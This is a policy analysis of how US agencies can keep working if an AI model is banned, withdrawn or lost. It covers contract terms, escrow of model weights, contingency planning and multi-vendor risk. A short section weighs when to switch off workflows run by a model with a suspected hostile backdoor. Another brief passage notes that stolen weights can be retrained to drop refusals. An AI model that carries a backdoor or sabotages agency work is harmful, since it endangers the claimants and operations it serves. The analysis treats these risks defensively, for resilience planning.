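There is little public evidence that agencies have written the rule on disabling systems into their contracts. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, reports that on 20 October the Pentagon sent its buyers templates with wording for AI contracts and requests to vendors. As Harper describes them, the templates carry out different instructions, on truthfulness and political neutrality in language models, and do not cover switching systems off.

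The relevant terms may be in agreements that the public cannot read, such as the Pentagon's May deals with eight AI companies. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* presents those deals as part of the same effort. They came before the memorandum, so the Pentagon would have had to amend any that did not already include the rule. The memorandum also has a classified annex, due by early September, which may contain more specific instructions.

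Jessica Tillipman, the procurement lawyer who doubted that the memorandum would change much by itself, had earlier called American "regulation by contract" flexible "yet profoundly inadequate" in *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026). NSPM-11 has some of the same weaknesses, since its protections can differ from one contract to the next and it creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court. A military unit could not use it to keep a model that its department had decided to drop.

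### Protection in one direction

The memorandum aims for a supply chain that "cannot be severed in times of conflict". But its rule on disabling systems applies only to companies and adversaries, although a commander who lost a model would have the same service gap if the government had withdrawn it. The termination rule makes it easier for the government to cut off a system. Officials can end a contract without first finding a tested substitute or giving users any minimum notice, and creating a waiver process is optional.

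This objection fits the Claude case well. The government ordered the removal, so a rule against vendors disabling systems would not have prevented any of the disruption in 2026.

Supporters of the memorandum have other replies besides the argument from accountability. The government can choose when to withdraw, and a one-year waiver is longer than the seven months the Pentagon needed to remove Claude. If agencies do bring in several vendors, losing any one will matter less, whoever causes the loss. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* describes this use of rival suppliers as a hedge against any of them becoming a choke point.

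The last reply is the most persuasive, but only once the other models can do the work. A vendor approved for classified networks is not a substitute until an agency has connected the vendor's model and tested it on the agency's tasks. The memorandum could have closed most of the gap by requiring a tested substitute or a written transition plan before any termination, except when a system was causing immediate harm. The government could still have chosen its suppliers freely, and vendors would still have had reason to fear losing their contracts.

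### A Dutch court orders an exit period

An agency without exit terms may still get help from a court. Rijkswaterstaat, the Dutch agency responsible for main roads and waterways, ran systems for tunnels, locks and bridges on VMware software, which lets one physical computer do the work of many. After the American company Broadcom bought VMware in late 2023, it moved customers to subscriptions. The agency's bill would have risen from €2.1 million to €4 million a year, according to Techzine's *Court orders VMware to provide support to Dutch ministry*.

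Broadcom extended the old support several times, the last time until 23 July 2025. In March 2025 Rijkswaterstaat told the company that it would leave VMware over the next two to three years and offered €2.2 million a year for support in the meantime. Broadcom refused five days later, according to GIXtools' *A timeline of Broadcom/VMware and Siemens licensing dispute*. In April the agency said it would go to court.

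A judge in The Hague ruled before the support ran out. The judge found that Broadcom had breached its "duty of care" by not helping adequately with the exit, according to GIXtools' *Dutch court forces Broadcom to support VMware migration*. Broadcom had to supply updates, fixes and technical support for up to two years, or pay €250,000 for each day it failed to, up to €25 million, about 12 times the agency's old annual bill. Computer Weekly reported that the support had to be reasonably priced.

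The case went from a threat to sue to an enforceable order in under three months, much faster than Anthropic's main appeal in Washington. But Rijkswaterstaat had several advantages. It ran essential infrastructure, had already decided to leave and was offering to pay. Broadcom wanted more money and did not object to how the agency used the software. A judge would probably be more reluctant to order an AI company to support a use the company considers wrong. The ruling was preliminary and applied Dutch law, so it is weak evidence of what courts elsewhere would do.

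It also helped that VMware's programs ran on the agency's own computers and would have kept running without support, so the court only had to order fixes and advice. With a hosted model, a court would have to order the vendor to keep running the model on its own computers for a customer it wanted to drop. If sanctions had forced the vendor out, a local court order could require it to break the law of its home country.

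Broadcom also refused to give Rijkswaterstaat the source code, the human-readable version of the program, which would have let the agency or a contractor maintain the software without Broadcom. Customers use escrow to prepare for such a refusal.

### How software escrow works

In software escrow, a third party holds a copy of a vendor's code and gives it to the customer if certain things happen. The vendor, the customer and the escrow company agree on four steps:

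1. Deposit: the vendor hands over the source code, with instructions for turning it into a working program, and adds each new version.
2. Verification: the escrow company checks the deposit. A basic check confirms that the files are there and readable, while a full one builds the program from them and runs it.
3. Release event: the customer claims that an agreed event has taken place, usually the vendor's insolvency or a failure to provide support. The vendor has a short period, often about ten business days, to object. If it does, an arbitrator or court decides.
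4. Right to use: the customer receives the code along with a licence, which typically allows it to maintain the software for its own purposes but not to sell it.

Many customers pay for the deposit but skip full verification, and may discover in a crisis that a file is missing. The licence is equally important, because without it a customer could hold a perfect copy that it has no right to run.

Bankruptcy law complicates the third step. US courts often refuse to enforce a term that takes effect only because a company has filed for bankruptcy. If the bankrupt company abandons a licence for intellectual property, Section 365(n) of the US Bankruptcy Code lets the customer keep its existing rights, including those in a related escrow agreement, as long as it continues to pay. Lawyers therefore try to give the customer a licence from the day it signs, even if the customer can use the code only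 after its release from escrow. The customer still has no right to maintenance or a hosted service from the bankrupt company. An agency that buys only access to a hosted model may have no licence to keep.

### Escrow for an AI model

Escrow suits ordinary software better than it suits AI models. A contractor with the source code of a payroll program can often correct a fault by changing a few lines. Nobody can edit model weights that way, and the weights do nothing without the rest of the system. Besides the weights, a useful deposit would contain the software that runs the model, its settings, the component that splits text into tokens, the filters that screen requests and answers, and the agency's fine-tuned versions. To verify the deposit, the escrow company would have to load the model on suitable computers and compare its answers with those of the live service.

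After release from escrow, the agency would need approved computers to run the model and engineers who understand the serving software. A model with a trillion weights would need at least 25 specialised chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each.

Suppose the vendor of the benefits office's model collapses without notice. The office takes 14 days to get the deposit, 90 days to buy computers and have them approved, and 20 days to install and test the model.

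| Response | Days without a model | Undecided claims |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the model with another | 120 | 18,000 |
| Use escrow, with no computers ready | 124 | 18,600 |
| Use escrow, with approved computers ready | 34 | 5,100 |

Escrow helps only if the office already has computers ready to run the AI system. Those computers could cost far more than the escrow agreement, and they would sit idle most of the time unless the office shared them or used them for other work.

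The escrow deposit may also contain a model the office no longer uses if nobody updates it. Even with a current deposit, escrow works best for covering the several months before the next system is in place.

Developers have strong reasons to refuse to put model weights in escrow. Anyone who steals the weights has the whole product and can retrain the model so that it no longer refuses harmful requests. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Sella Nevo and colleagues, describes 38 ways attackers might steal weights, and every escrow deposit would give them another target. Escrow companies are used to protecting business software from competitors, while a leading model would attract foreign intelligence services. Encryption would help, especially if the escrow company and the customer each held part of the key, but the weights become vulnerable again when someone decrypts them to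 run or verify the model.

An export control order like the one the US government issued in June 2026 could prevent an American escrow company from releasing model weights to a foreign government. A ministry could ask for the weights to be deposited in its own country, but that is the arrangement the developer and the US government would be least likely to accept.

Escrow may be more practical for smaller companies that build products around someone else's model. Their code is less dangerous if it leaks, needs no special chips and is more likely to be lost, since small companies fail more often. If the Los Angeles school district had held AllHere's code in escrow, a contractor might have been able to restart the chatbot. The contractor would still have needed access to the underlying models and help from people who understood the code.

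### Release after a policy dispute

The parties to an escrow agreement can choose almost any event to trigger release of the model, including the vendor's refusal to continue service because it objects to how the government uses the model. The clause might cover any case where the vendor suspends or ends service for a reason other than non-payment or unlawful use. The government would then receive the model when the vendor most opposed giving it access.

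A vendor that cares about its limits would insist on writing them into the release licence, since a vendor willing to drop them on release might as well drop them in the main contract. The government could then keep using the model under the old restrictions, but not for the disputed purpose, which might give it several months to move elsewhere.

Escrow would not have helped the Pentagon in 2026, because the Pentagon already had a working copy of Claude and escrow cannot protect an agency from a ban by its own government.

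No government contract or formal proposal to put a leading model's weights in escrow has appeared in public discussion of the Claude dispute. NSPM-11 does not mention escrow, and neither do the published accounts of GSA's clause. Agencies that use deployed copies have a simpler option, because they or their contractors already hold the weights. They can negotiate a licence to keep running the copy for a fixed period, such as a year, after the contract ends for any reason. This requires no third party and creates no extra copy that could be stolen, and the computers running the model are already approved. The vendor could keep its limits on use during that period, and the agency would have time to test a replacement.

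## Continuity planning inside an agency

Good contract terms give an agency more time, but its staff still need to know what to do on the day the model stops. US agencies already plan for losing computer systems, mostly to fires, power cuts and hackers, and much of the method also applies to AI. The main difference is that an agency expects to get the same system back after a fire, but has to manage permanently without a model that has been banned or retired.

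### The standard method

The basic manual is the *Contingency Planning Guide for Federal Information Systems* (2010), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Every federal information system must have a contingency plan, and the guide divides the planning into seven steps. The agency sets a policy, works out how an outage would affect its operations, takes preventive measures, chooses recovery strategies, writes the plan, tests it with trained staff and keeps it up to date.

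NIST calls the study of an outage's effects a business impact analysis. Managers list the processes that use a system and decide how long each could stop. The maximum tolerable downtime is the longest disruption to a process that its owner will accept. The recovery time objective is the longest that one system can be unavailable without putting that limit at risk. It normally has to be shorter than the maximum tolerable downtime, because staff need time to work through the backlog. In NIST's illustration, an office can go 72 hours without processing invoices but only 36 without answering inquiries.

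Planners also set a recovery point objective, which limits how old the restored data may be. The nearest equivalent for an AI model is the date when the agency last saved its prompts, fine-tuning examples and graded answers.

The Federal Emergency Management Agency's directive *Federal Executive Branch Continuity Program Management Requirements* (2024) requires agencies to be able to sustain their essential functions, the work that must continue through any emergency, for at least 30 days or until normal operations resume. Agencies must also write continuity requirements for the same period into their contracts and plan for disruptions longer than 30 days.

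The directive's main options are spreading work across several sites, handing it to another office, moving staff elsewhere and making systems harder to knock out. These suit a flooded building or a regional power cut, but a ban on an AI model removes it from every site on the same day. The directive's time scale doesn't fit either, since replacing a model can take several months. These rules may change, because the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Efficiency Through State and Local Preparedness* (2025) announced a review of all federal continuity policies.

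Companies had a similar gap in their planning. Stephanie Nivinskus, a communications consultant, had published a plan for losing an AI vendor that covered outages, falling quality and price changes. Six weeks later, the June order took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. Nivinskus's *A sudden federal directive makes your AI playbook vulnerable* added government action to the list and recommended a weekly ten-minute check of AI policy news.

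### A benefits office without its model

The hypothetical benefits office receives 400 claims every working day. Its 25 caseworkers can each decide 16 a day with the model or 10 by hand. Suppose the model also picks out the 10% of new claims that come from people with no money for food or rent. The law in this example requires a decision on those urgent claims within 5 working days and on the rest within 30.

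Sorting a claim by hand takes three minutes, so sorting 400 claims a day takes 20 hours, which requires three people working seven and a half hours each. Deciding those claims by hand takes another 40 people. The office therefore needs 43 people to keep up without the model, 18 more than it has.

If all 25 caseworkers decide claims in the order they arrive, they get through 250 a day and the backlog grows by 150 a day, reaching 4,500 after 30 days. By the end of day *t*, 400*t* claims have arrived, so the office reaches the last of them on day 400*t* ÷ 250, or 1.6*t*, after a wait of 0.6*t* days. Claims that arrive at the end of day 9 wait more than 5 days, so the office misses its first urgent deadline on day 14. Claims that arrive at the end of day 51 wait more than 30 days, so it misses its first ordinary deadline on day 81.

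If three of the 25 sort claims instead, the other 22 decide 220 a day and the backlog reaches 5,400 after 30 days. Each day they decide all 40 new urgent claims and have time for 180 ordinary ones, while 360 ordinary claims arrive. An ordinary claim that arrives on day *t* then waits *t* days, and the office misses its first ordinary deadline on day 61. Sorting makes the backlog larger and ordinary claims late sooner, but people without money for food get a decision the day they apply.

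| Staff without the model | Claims decided per day | Backlog after 30 days | First urgent deadline missed | First ordinary deadline missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25, none sorting | 250 | 4,500 | Day 14 | Day 81 |
| 25, three sorting | 220 | 5,400 | None | Day 61 |
| 31, three sorting | 280 | 3,600 | None | None in a 90-day gap |
| 43, three sorting | 400 | 0 | None | None |

The office can meet its legal deadlines with far fewer than 43 people. By the end of a 90-day gap, it must have decided every ordinary claim from the first 60 days, which is 360 × 60 = 21,600 claims, or 240 a day. The 40 urgent claims a day bring the total to 280, which takes 28 caseworkers and three sorters. These 31 people would leave a backlog of 10,800 claims. Once a replacement arrived, they could decide 496 claims a day even if it were no faster than the old model, at 16 claims per person, enough to clear every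 claim before its deadline.

With its existing 25 staff and sorting done by hand, the office can go 60 working days without the model before it breaks the law. This is its maximum tolerable downtime. If lack of practice makes staff a fifth slower, which is uncertain from the research, the limit drops to 48 days. Replacing the model takes 120 days, so even with 30 days' notice the office would be without one for 90 days and needs a fallback.

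### What each fallback costs

If a caseworker costs the office $80,000 a year, keeping six spare caseworkers, enough to meet the deadlines in a 90-day gap, costs $480,000 a year, and keeping 18 costs $1.44 million. NIST considers manual work acceptable only for short disruptions, and a budget office would quickly notice spare staff. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reported an Agriculture Department IT official's view that staff cuts had made human checking of AI impractical. An agency with too few people to check a model's work is even less likely to have enough people to do the work themselves.

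The advantage of manual work over the alternatives is that no ban, outage or sanction can take it away. The office can keep some of its ability to work manually by having each caseworker work without the model one day in twenty. Each caseworker makes six fewer decisions that day, so the office loses 150 decisions every 20 days, only about half of one caseworker's output. The office also learns how fast its staff are without the model.

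The office could instead keep a second approved vendor in use, sending it a quarter of the claims every day. Maintaining the second connection takes half an engineer's time, which costs $80,000 a year. Testing a new model on both sorting and decisions takes about 240 reviewer hours, or roughly $10,000 a year if the vendor replaces its model annually, bringing the total to about $90,000. Daily use keeps the second model tested and, on some clouds, available. But the two models may sort the same claim differently, so the office has to check that a claimant's treatment doesn't depend on which model processed the form.

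An open-weight model on the government's own computers is more expensive. A server with two suitable chips might cost $100,000, or $25,000 a year over four years. An engineer to maintain it and the yearly tests bring the total to about $195,000 a year. The model keeps running if a vendor refuses service or another country imposes sanctions, but it is likely to be weaker than the office's main model, and the office depends on one engineer. Emil Michael said in May 2026 that the Pentagon was adopting open-source models (Jain 2026, *Pentagon CTO Calls Anthropic's Mythos A 'National Security Moment'*).

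Purchasing rules could still hinder continuity planning. Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and others objected that GSA's draft AI clause might exclude open-source AI (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*).

| Fallback | Yearly cost in the example | Time to take over | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six spare caseworkers | $480,000 | Same day | Managers find other work for them or cut the posts |
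| Second vendor, in daily use | $90,000 | Hours, if it has capacity | One event can remove both vendors |
| Open-weight model on government computers | $195,000 | Hours, if the server is already approved | Weaker answers, and few staff able to run it |

These costs are invented, but fairly large changes to them would not alter the ranking, because the second vendor replaces work the first would have done and the spare staff do not. The best plan for this office is probably a second vendor plus regular practice doing the work by hand. Practice matters most for the three people who would sort claims, since those three are enough to protect the urgent claimants even if no model is available.

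### The Pentagon's change of mind

The Pentagon had no second model on its classified networks when its dispute with Anthropic began. Michael told Fortune (2026) that he saw the problem after the January raid in Venezuela, when he imagined a refusal or a failure during the next operation. He raised it with Hegseth, and the Pentagon's leaders realised that they were "potentially so dependent on a software provider without another alternative".

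Michael has since called relying on one model a mistake, whichever company made it. Defense One's *Pentagon will ‘never again’ rely on a single AI provider, official says* (2026) reports that in May he promised the military would "never again" be "single-threaded". He also explained that a contract with another vendor would have been little use at the time, because putting software on classified systems takes so much work that he could not simply have turned on a few other models.

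He wanted several vendors partly for quality. He told Vincent and other reporters in September that with a single vendor, the Pentagon might have been tied to a model that fell behind its rivals. A department that buys several models to get the best one for each job can end up without a backup for any of them. Defense One also quoted Rand Waldron, an Oracle vice president, who told Nextgov/FCW that he expected different models to handle coding, data analysis, supply chains and targeting. If the targeting model becomes unavailable, the coding model can replace it only if somebody has already tested it on targeting.

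### Why two vendors protect less than they seem to

If an agency has a 5% chance of losing each of two vendors in a given year, and the two risks are independent, its chance of losing both that year is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%, or once in 400 years on average.

Suppose each of two vendors has a 5% annual risk of being removed, and a fifth of that risk comes from causes that would remove both. The chance of such a shared event is 0.2 × 0.05 = 1%. Each vendor also has a separate 4% risk, and the chance that both of those happen in the same year is 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.16%. The total chance of losing both vendors is about 1.2% a year, or once in 86 years. That is more than four times the 0.25% chance if the risks were independent, but still far below the 5% risk of relying on one vendor.

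| Vendors | Chance of losing all, independent risks | Chance of losing all, a fifth of the risk shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 1.16% |
| 3 | 0.01% | 1.01% |

A third vendor adds little protection when the vendors share risks. Reducing the shared portion of the risk from a fifth to a tenth helps more, cutting the chance that an office with two vendors loses both in a year to 0.7%. The estimate that assumes independent losses also counts years in which the office loses one vendor in January and the other in December, after it has had time to replace the first. When both losses have a shared cause, the office doesn't get that time.

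The shared causes are easy to overlook because they sit outside the models:

- Two models may run on the same cloud host, or depend on the same network company. An outage at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, took down ChatGPT and Claude together for over three hours on 18 November 2025, according to *AI Operational Resilience* (2026).
- They may reach staff through the same integrator. Maven now offers several models, but all of them come through Palantir, and a dispute with Palantir would remove the lot.
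- They may be subject to the same contract policy. Hegseth's "any lawful use" rule applies to every Pentagon AI vendor. GSA's new clause does much the same across civilian purchases, and some of the companies and experts who welcomed it still worry about how it will work, as Will (2026) found in *‘Hallelujah’*. If several vendors reject a term like this, an agency could lose them all at once.

NSPM-11's multi-vendor requirement mostly reduces the risk from any one company. To reduce the risks that vendors share, the benefits office should choose a second vendor that uses a different cloud and a different integrator, even if its model is slightly worse. The office cannot easily escape a government-wide contract policy, so it also needs staff who can do some of the work by hand.

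A second vendor makes small disruptions more common. If the risks are independent, the chance of losing at least one of the two in a year is nearly 10%, about twice the chance of losing a single vendor. Each loss matters much less, but the office has to find and test a new backup every time. It may also have to compete for capacity, because other customers of a banned model will be moving to the same few rivals.

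### How fast to remove a system

When an agency has to remove a model and no substitute is ready, it can compare the daily harm of keeping the model, such as errors, leaks or the risk of sabotage, with the daily harm of going without it, such as late claims or missed intelligence. If keeping the model does more harm, the agency should switch it off immediately. Otherwise, it should keep the model until the substitute is ready.

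The total harm is the daily harm of keeping the model times the days it stays on, plus the daily harm of going without it times the days in the gap before its replacement is ready. Each extra day with the model shortens the gap by a day, so if both daily harms are constant, no date in between is better than both removing the model immediately and keeping it until the replacement is ready. In practice, the daily harm usually grows as the gap gets longer. The benefits office can go 60 days without the model before any claim is late, so if the replacement will take 120 days, the office might keep a mildly faulty model for the first 60 and work by hand for the rest.

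An agency should make this comparison separately for each workflow. Suppose one agency uses the same model for four jobs, and officials estimate the harm in thousands of dollars a day:

| Workflow | Harm of the gap | Harm of keeping, hostile backdoor | Harm of keeping, contract dispute | Days of work to replace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting memos | 1 | 3 | 0.1 | 1 |
| An agent that pays approved claims | 20 | 500 | 1 | 40 |
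| Searching policy documents | 2 | 4 | 0.1 | 5 |
| Sorting claims | 30 | 10 | 1 | 60 |

If the model has a backdoor, somebody hostile may be able to control it. The agency should switch off the payment agent, the memo tool and the policy search at once, because leaving any of them running would do more harm than losing it. It should disconnect the sorting tool from everything else but keep using it until a substitute is ready. Caseworkers read every claim, so a corrupted sorting tool can at worst put claims in the wrong order.

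In the contract dispute, the vendor is still supplying a working model under the old terms. In all four workflows, keeping the model does less harm than losing it, so the agency should not switch it off in any of them until the replacement is running.

Engineers can't replace everything at once, so they should start with the workflow where a day of work removes the most continuing harm. In the backdoor case, the memo tool comes first at $1,000 per day of work, then the payment agent at $500, the policy search at $400 and the sorter at $167. The order happens to be the same in the contract dispute. If the engineers follow it and work on one job at a time, they finish on day 106, with the total harm shown below.

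| What the agency does | Hostile backdoor | Contract dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Switch everything off on the first day | $4.1 million | $4.1 million |
| Keep everything until it is replaced | $21.7 million | $0.15 million |
| Compare the harms for each workflow | $2.0 million | $0.15 million |

Officials will seldom be sure that a backdoor exists. The payment agent's figure of $500,000 a day is based on a 10% chance of an attack that would cost $5 million a day. Keeping the agent would do as much expected harm as losing it even if the chance were only 0.4%, so weak evidence is enough to justify switching it off. A corrupted model in the sorter might cost $100,000 a day, so officials would have to think an attack at least 30% likely before switching it off.

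When the concern is a backdoor, the agency should cut off the dangerous workflows before announcing anything, because an attacker who hears that the model will be removed in six months has a reason to use the backdoor first. In a contract dispute, early notice does no harm and lets the vendor help with the move. CISA's 48-hour order to disconnect Ivanti devices resembles the backdoor case, since hackers were already inside the devices.

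The removal of Claude mixed the two. In her March memo, Kirsten Davies warned of "potential catastrophic risks to the warfighter", as CBS News reported, but gave units 180 days to phase Claude out. Six months is reasonable for a contract dispute, but hard to defend for the most sensitive systems if a catastrophe was likely. Her test for exemptions touched on both harms, but the rule described here would have required units to estimate and compare them.

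Officials supply the numbers for this rule, and those who want a vendor removed can exaggerate the danger. Written estimates at least give a judge or inspector something to check. US supply chain law requires a finding, and a comparison like this would also support that finding much better than a general warning about risk.

### Exercises that test the loss of AI

The FEMA directive already requires agencies to test the recovery plans for critical information systems every year. Agencies must also rehearse their most important functions every year and other essential functions every two years, and write a report on what went wrong. FEMA wants tests to resemble everyday working conditions. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the largest US health programs, requires its systems to have contingency plans, and its *Information System Contingency Plan (ISCP) Exercise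 Handbook* sets out yearly exercises for those plans.

An agency could meet these requirements by testing how it works without AI. The benefits office might turn off its model for a day without warning, have three people sort that day's claims by hand, and compare their work with the model's. One day is too short to show a backlog, but the office would learn whether anyone still has the written instructions, whether the second vendor's connection works, and whether 10 claims a day is realistic.

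No US agency appears to have published the results of a test of how well its staff work without AI. Agencies send their exercise reports to FEMA and need not release them, so some may have run such a test privately. The nearest public example is Global Resilience Federation's *AI Interrupted*, an online exercise held on 24 June 2026 and open to federal, state and local officials. Participants worked through a disruptive AI scenario, looked for hidden dependence on AI and tested the lowest level of service they could accept. Holland & Knight's *AI Interrupted* (2026) describes an earlier session in April, which a lawyer from the firm helped to lead. The organisers have not published what participants found. A three-hour discussion can reveal that a plan is missing, but it can't measure how fast people work without a model.

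Most other government exercises on AI have treated it as a threat or a tool. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise* covers security incidents in systems that use AI. The U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026) describes an April meeting with 14 senior cybersecurity executives about adopting AI faster. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in which senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France played cabinet members in a simulated AI crisis. These exercises are useful, but an official could do well in all of them without knowing which of the ministry's services would stop if a vendor left.

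### What auditors have found missing

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, has criticised how agencies buy and manage AI but has not yet examined how they would cope without it. *Agencies Should Collect and Apply Lessons Learned to Improve Future Procurements* (GAO, April 2026) called on agencies to record what they learn from buying AI and use it in later purchases. Offices that replaced Claude in March have information that other agencies need, such as how long approval took, which prompts failed and which uses nobody had known about. Without a shared record, the next agency to lose a model will have to learn this for itself.

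In October 2026, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* looked at the Defense Department, which had reported 378 AI uses as of February, the month of the ban. GAO found problems with collaboration and staffing in the office responsible for safe and trustworthy AI. It recommended that the office define roles in the forum where officials settle such issues, and address its own shortage of suitable staff. It also suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to carry out GAO's earlier AI recommendations. None of the new recommendations covers planning for the loss of a model, although the department had just spent seven months replacing one.

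An agency that has a tested fallback for its own model may still be exposed through the power, phone and payment companies it relies on, so its business impact analysis should cover which models those companies use. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warned in *Load-Bearing*, published by the Carnegie Endowment on 3 December, that US critical infrastructure was adopting AI faster than anyone could protect against the risks.
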